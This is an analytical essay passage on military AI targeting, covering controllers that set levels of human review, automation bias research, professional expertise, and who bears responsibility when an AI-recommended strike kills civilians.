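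Their most detailed remedy is a controller that sets how much human checking each target gets. Its inputs are the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. Each can be low, moderate or high, which gives nine rules. If both are low, people verify the output of every step. If both are high, software runs every step until a leader reviews the result and authorizes the strike. The controller uses fuzzy logic, so a confidence score can count as 80 percent high and 20 percent moderate. Several rules then apply in part, and the controller averages them.

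Pfaff and colleagues say the controller counters automation bias by alerting people when the machine's output is uncertain. This would help with doubtful cases, but automation bias does the most damage when a machine reports high confidence in a wrong output, and the controller would reduce checking in those cases. A version of the convoy tool that treated missing data as evidence of safety would have reported high confidence. The staff would also depend on the machine to flag its own unreliable outputs. Random checks of high-confidence outputs would partly fix this.

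The same monograph has a simpler and better idea, which is to compare how often analysts overturn a model's calls with how often those calls should be wrong. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the calls it makes with 80 percent confidence should be wrong, so analysts should overturn around 100 out of 500 such calls. Chance alone would seldom take the number below 80 or above 120, so something is probably wrong if they overturn only 15.

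However, this number alone is not enough to identify the problem. The analysts may be approving calls without checking them, or the model may be more accurate than its confidence scores suggest. Analysts could also overturn exactly 100 calls but choose the wrong ones. An army could distinguish these possibilities by planting cases with known answers in the queue and recording how often analysts catch false calls and wrongly reject true ones.

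### AI as professional knowledge

These remedies require people who know what a confidence score means. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels an object a tank with 80 percent confidence. A commander may reasonably fire if the remaining 20 percent is spread over rocks and wrecked vehicles, but may reasonably refuse if it is a 20 percent chance of a school bus.

Their larger argument is about the Army as a profession. A profession applies specialized knowledge on society's behalf, certifies its own members, and in return has the autonomy to make decisions within its field, as doctors do when they prescribe drugs. If companies hold the knowledge that targeting depends on, the Army risks losing some of that autonomy, and eventually the public's trust that it can do the job. In the XVIII Airborne Corps project they studied, the government owned the data and the results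 but did not own the algorithm or have direct access to it. They warn that an army in this position could become a bureaucracy that manages civilian experts while a few soldiers bear the risk.

They therefore want the Army to teach and certify skills in AI and data science, and to promote people for having them. When they wrote, the Army had created three skill codes for AI specialists, but a search of its assignment system found three officers with one of the codes and none with the other two. Changing the skills attached to a position and then filling it could take three years or more. They recommend additional skill codes, jobs open to officers from several specialties, and possibly a technology corps modeled on the Army's logistics corps.

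The comparison with medicine also suggests a limit to the argument. Doctors rely on scanners they could not build, but medicine remains a profession because they can judge whether a scan is good enough to base treatment on. The Army can likewise keep its authority without writing its own algorithms, provided it has the right to test them, people who can design the tests, and the power to stop using a product that fails. A contract that denied it these would threaten its autonomy more than a shortage of programmers would.

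### Whether training works

Teaching soldiers about AI may not make them less prone to automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment on the link between AI knowledge and this bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least AI experience were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most.

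Pfaff and colleagues describe three levels of AI education in the Army's plans. Senior leaders get the lowest, a short course. If the pattern holds for officers, that course could give a skeptical general just enough knowledge to make over-reliance most likely. But Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge rather than training them, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the pattern. Their participants were also members of the public with no professional training in identifying aircraft, and no lives depended on their answers.

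An older experiment did vary the training. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave individuals and two-person crews simulated tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training that focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people followed the aid's bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which they missed problems the aid did not report. Two-person crews did no better than individuals.

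Both results matter for Pfaff's remedies. General AI literacy is probably less useful against automation bias than practice with a system that gives wrong advice, but even that may not help soldiers notice a target or a school bus that the software missed. Someone needs to search part of the raw data without seeing the machine's results. A second reviewer who looks at the same screen may also accept those results.

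It is harder to establish whether officers trust AI too much or too little. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they did not trust AI automatically. Their trust depended on how the military used and supervised a system, and some supported adopting AI that they did not trust. These findings do not suggest blind faith, but the survey measured attitudes in a classroom. An officer who sincerely reports distrust may still approve a machine's target when the queue is long and the commander is waiting. Distrust is not automatically safer, either. The crew of the USS Vincennes had the correct altitude of an Iranian airliner on their screens when they shot it down.

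## Who answers for harm when people and machines decide together

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. The Vincennes shootdown was different because investigators could name people who had misread correct data.

Pfaff argued in 2020 that people maintain norms by holding one another to them. If workers habitually arrive late and nobody objects, their colleagues start arriving late too, and eventually the workplace has no rule about punctuality. He thinks the laws of war could erode in the same way if nobody is held responsible for violating them.

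With an ordinary weapon, an investigator can in principle trace an unjust death to someone who misused the weapon, built it badly or designed it poorly. An AI system can also make a mistake while working as designed, in circumstances its designers did not foresee, and examining its neural network may not reveal why. The developer, the manufacturer and the operator may all have done their jobs. The machine cannot answer for the death either, because it neither understands nor cares what its output means. Pfaff expects such cases to give people a reason to use machines more often, and to blame the machines when a person was at fault. After enough violations for which no one was held responsible, armies would rarely apply the rules even to people.

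Blameless accidents probably do less damage to a norm than this suggests. If a shell with an undetectable flaw falls short and destroys a house, the army can investigate, pay the family and withdraw the rest of the batch. Nobody concludes that shelling houses is acceptable. A false excuse is worse because it leaves a real violation unanswered and shows others how to get away with the next one. Pfaff gives no example of an army using AI as such an excuse, so the erosion he describes is a prediction, though a plausible one. It could happen even without a real responsibility gap, as long as outsiders cannot tell a real gap from an invented one.

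### Child soldiers

According to Pfaff, the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu takes a stricter view and would ban AI systems and prosecute the people who deploy them. Liu argues that international law makes it a crime to bring children into combat, however they behave there, partly because of what it does to the children and partly because it puts "irresponsible entities" on the battlefield. He considers AI systems irresponsible in the same sense.

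Pfaff considers replying that people often escape punishment for harm done with ordinary weapons, and that an unpunished crime damages a norm as much as one that cannot be punished. But he recognizes that an army that fails to punish wrongdoers can start doing so, while it is unclear what it should do when there is no wrongdoer.

A better reply to Liu's comparison is that armies have long used dogs, which cannot answer for whom they bite, and their handlers answer for them. The ban on child soldiers exists largely to protect children, and that reason does not apply to software. Liu's comparison still supports a worry about control, since a handler knows roughly what a dog will do and an officer may not know this about a neural network.

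### Pfaff's terms for using AI

Pfaff denies that military AI is evil in itself. He argues that states owe their citizens a defense, and owe the soldiers who provide it every advantage and the least possible risk. A ban that made defeat or soldiers' deaths more likely would therefore itself be a moral failure. He also cites law professor Geoffrey Corn's warning that soldiers may come to see the law as a fiction if it forbids methods that make obvious military sense.

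Pfaff accepts that the duty to soldiers is not enough to make AI permissible. Nerve gas might also give them an advantage, after all. The duty is still a reason against a ban, but he makes permission depend on whether people can control the systems well enough to be responsible for them.

Campaigners call this "meaningful human control", but they disagree with governments and each other about what it requires. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an activist group, wants operators to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and the means to abort an attack. Pfaff objects that existing weapons fail this test, because soldiers rarely have full awareness and a rifleman cannot call back a bullet. His objection is fair about aborting, but the rifleman has picked out the target himself, and AI takes over or influences that step.

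His own conditions are less demanding:

- Acquisition officials, designers, programmers, manufacturers, commanders and operators all do their jobs with the laws of war in mind.
- Commanders and operators know what the machine is doing, and enough about how it works to understand how it will interpret instructions and produce output.
- They can prevent violations, either by authorizing every potentially harmful action or by monitoring the machine and stopping it.
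- Where operators cannot intervene, commanders use the system only if they can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

Pfaff also wants international law to include a rule on trust. Operators would have to justify their trust in any fact or judgment from the machine, and they might be responsible for any violation if the justification was inadequate. They would also have to stop using a system when changing conditions made violations likely.

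The rule would usefully end "the computer said so" as a defense, but it puts the burden on people who have little of the relevant information. An operator can't test a classifier during a shift and may never have seen the results of anyone else's tests. It would be fairer to make the people who approve a system state in writing where it works and where it fails, and to hold operators responsible for ignoring that statement. Pfaff calls for separate standards for designers, manufacturers and acquisition officials, but he doesn't say what each group's standard would require.

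### Whether sharing responsibility dilutes it

Spreading responsibility cannot fully close the gap. If five people have each done everything that could reasonably be expected of them, there is no blame to share. Pfaff concedes that some unaccountable errors will remain, but his measures reduce their number by giving each person more responsibility. For example, once a designer has a duty to test a classifier on farmland, the designer may be to blame for a death that would otherwise have been nobody's fault.

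Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, denies that AI creates an accountability gap. If nobody is accountable, he argues, it is because an institution chose that arrangement or was negligent. His model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. He holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for judging the context, commanders for authorizing the system's use, and states for the legal framework. Filler thinks this division makes accountability clearer because it assigns responsibility to those who have the authority.

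The captain is a less helpful example than Filler suggests. He says that a captain's responsibility is absolute, but also that navies remove leaders for failing to build organizations that act responsibly without supervision. A captain who trained her crew well and had a collision anyway would be responsible by the first standard but not by the second. Removing her would ensure that somebody answered for the collision, but it would not make her blameworthy. An army could treat AI the same way and always remove an officer when its use causes harm. This would to some extent protect the norm that somebody answers for harm, but it would ruin the careers of some careful people.

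Filler also describes how sharing responsibility goes wrong. Software breaks a lethal decision into data collection, classification, confidence scores and recommendations, so everyone involved can think of themselves as a technician. Yet the arrangement he recommends divides the work in much the same way, and it will help only if people know beforehand what they will have to answer for. Logs can show afterward who approved what, but he points out that a record of a decision does not make anyone accountable for it.

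Blaming designers too doesn't have to reduce the commander's blame. If an acquisition official waives a test and a commander ignores a warning, both can be fully to blame. The more practical danger is that each institution will have a plausible case against the others, and an investigation will stall.

Pfaff's list also leaves out the people who fit a system into an existing organization. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call them integrators in *Integrators at War*, and argue that neglecting them leads people to blame "design faults" or "user error" when something goes wrong. Integrators are supposed to tell developers how officials will use a system and make sure the officials understand what it shows them.

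Müller and colleagues give Japanese naval communication in 1942 as one example of poor integration. The Japanese kept reusing the codeword "AF", and American codebreakers used a false message about a water shortage on Midway to confirm that it meant Midway. Müller and colleagues say better-trained users would have varied their codewords. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the Americans must already have broken into the code to read the Japanese report that AF was short of water.

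They write mainly about the decision to go to war, where accountability is harder to establish than it is for a single strike. Investigators can often find out who was in a truck, but they can't find out what would have happened if a state had not started a war. Their point also applies to targeting, where someone who leaves a warning off the commander's screen may contribute more to a wrongful death than the programmer or the operator.

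### A strike on a farm truck

Pfaff ends *Fighting with Data* with an unresolved dilemma about accountability. If knowledge belongs to a whole team of people and machines, it is hard to attribute it to one commander. Commanders are currently judged by what they should have known, which could discourage them from using systems they cannot fully understand. Judging them only by what they can know would remove this deterrent, but the machine's opacity could then excuse human failure.

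Suppose targeting software labels a truck in irrigated farmland as a rocket launcher, with 91 percent confidence. A captain has 72 seconds to decide. He looks at the image and approves the strike, which kills four farm workers who were moving irrigation pipes. The colonel who brought the system into the area had not asked how it performed on farmland. The verdict on her depends on what investigators find:

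| What investigators find | Judged by what she should have known | Judged by what she could know when the strike took place |
|---|---|---|
| A report in her headquarters' files says that 20 out of 100 "launcher" labels on farmland were wrong | At fault, because she should have read it | At fault, because the report was available |
| Nobody had tested the system on farmland | At fault, because new terrain was an obvious reason to ask for a test | Excused, because there was no result to know |
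| The system had passed thorough tests on farmland, and a rare combination of pipes and low sun misled it | Not at fault | Not at fault |

The standards disagree only in the second case. There, the more lenient one perversely gives commanders a reason not to order tests, since a missing result could not be used against them as a bad one could. In the third case, the colonel is not at fault under either standard, so choosing between them does not close the responsibility gap.

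The dilemma is less serious than it looks because "can know" has two meanings. Nobody could learn in 72 seconds how the classifier handles irrigation pipes, but the colonel could have asked for a test two months earlier. If the standard includes what she could have found out before deploying the system, it leads to the same verdicts as "should have known" in all three cases. The stricter standard requires her to know where the system has been tested and how often it failed there, but not to understand the neural network. This would rightly deter her from using the system where it hasn't been tested.

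Pfaff asks how much knowledge is enough but does not answer the question. Filler says that a commander who cannot explain when, why and under what conditions a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Officers can use good test data to explain when a system is reliable, but strictly requiring them to explain why would rule out many neural networks, including some with excellent records. Neither writer says what a commander should do if the enemy attacks tomorrow and testing the system would take a month.

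The international doctrine of command responsibility would probably not make the colonel a criminal in any of these cases. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. That liability requires an underlying crime. The captain honestly believed he was striking a launcher, which would normally rule out the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, and a classifier cannot commit a crime. The Army could still discipline the colonel for neglecting her duty. Pfaff's "should have known" therefore better describes how an army holds its officers to account than what a war crimes court could do about this strike.

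The US rule on human judgment would not help much more. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, reads the directive as keeping people in or on the loop for now, but its wording does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive also covers weapons, whereas the software in this example only recommended a target. The captain's approval would count as human judgment on paper, even if 72 seconds left little time for it.

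*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum decision time, on the grounds that operators without at least a few seconds simply approve what the system recommends. The captain had many times that. It would help more to adopt ARI's proposal that Congress require documentation of a system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses before the government awards a contract. ARI proposes this because it regards opacity and brittleness as problems for designers, rather than operators, to solve. The documentation would ease both sides of Pfaff's dilemma. A colonel who had it could not plead ignorance of anything in it, and she would have less reason to fear blame for something no one had told her.

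### Guilt without fault

The captain may feel responsible for the four deaths whatever the investigators decide. Alexander, a US Navy officer, calls this kind of involvement moral enmeshment. He thinks operators will remain morally involved in what their machines do, even when a machine makes the final decision. He is responding to the expectation that autonomous weapons will spare soldiers from moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

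Pfaff's evidence includes bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots and sometimes held funerals for them. He also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Other people should not blame the driver, but they would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander.

This is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because the robots were disposing of bombs and grief for a robot is different from guilt about what it did. Alexander also cites research that found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. That counts against the idea that distance protects people psychologically, but human drone crews still decide whether to kill, so the finding does not show how they would react if a machine made that decision.

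Alexander sometimes treats feeling responsible as being responsible, but the truck driver's guilt makes sense even though he did nothing wrong. An operator's guilt therefore cannot fill a responsibility gap. It makes the gap more unfair, because the captain may suffer for years over deaths that his institution says were nobody's fault. Or the institution may blame him. Filler warns that senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge and control, which pushes accountability down the ranks. Pfaff's rule on justified trust could make that shift easier if armies enforced it against operators and not against the people who chose the system.

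### Respect for the people killed

Pfaff takes another objection from Robert Sparrow's earlier work on autonomous weapons, one that would remain even if somebody always answered for a machine's mistakes. Drawing on Kant, Sparrow argues that killing in war is compatible with respect only if there is a relation between persons, which a machine cannot take part in. The attacker has to recognize that the target is a person and have reasons that take account of this, though the two do not have to meet and the target does not have to know about the attack.

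Pfaff compares this to a machine that sentences criminals. It might consider more evidence than a human judge, but it could not ask what it would have done in the defendant's place, or find a reason for mercy that nobody had programmed into it. Many people would think such a sentence wrong even if a good judge would have given the same one. Paul Scharre replied that no tradition of war gives an enemy the right to a dignified death. Pfaff thinks this misses the point, because Sparrow objects to how the attacker makes the decision, not to how the victim dies.

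Pfaff draws his answer from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who holds that people who follow a general principle can be said to act for a person's sake if the principle sometimes benefits that person and never disadvantages them. Pfaff applies this to civilians. If AI makes targeting more precise, eliminates killings caused by rage, revenge or fatigue, and puts nobody at greater risk, then a state that uses it acts for the sake of everyone affected. The state respects them through its choice of policy, even if no person considers them individually before a strike.

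Whether any real system meets this condition is a factual question, and reducing total deaths is not enough to meet it. Suppose human targeting would mistakenly kill five farmers and five townspeople in a year, and AI targeting would kill seven farmers and one townsperson. The total falls from ten to eight, but the farmers are worse off, so the army cannot claim to be acting for their sake. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cities could easily produce this pattern.

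The number of strikes matters too. If AI halves the mistaken deaths per strike but allows three times as many strikes, mistaken deaths rise by half, unless the additional strikes shorten the war. Pfaff worries elsewhere in the article that safer weapons may make leaders more willing to use force, but he doesn't include this in the calculation. "Precision" is also ambiguous. The missile that hit the farm truck was precise in the sense that it hit exactly what the captain had approved. Pfaff's case for better targeting rests mainly on the general advantages of machines, such as not getting angry, and he gives no figures for civilian deaths with and without AI.

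Sparrow could accept figures showing that machines don't kill more people and still object, since he never claimed that they do. Pfaff himself says that it seems wrong to leave decisions about civilians' lives to a lethal AI system, even when its judgment is correct. Applbaum's principle gives a reason to think that the policy can be respectful, but the relation that Sparrow says is missing from the individual killing would still be missing.

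The objection is weaker against decision-support systems, because a person still decides, and Sparrow accepts that this can preserve the relation. But that depends on what the person considers when deciding. The captain had 72 seconds to work out whether the truck was a rocket launcher, and he may not have thought about the people in it at all.
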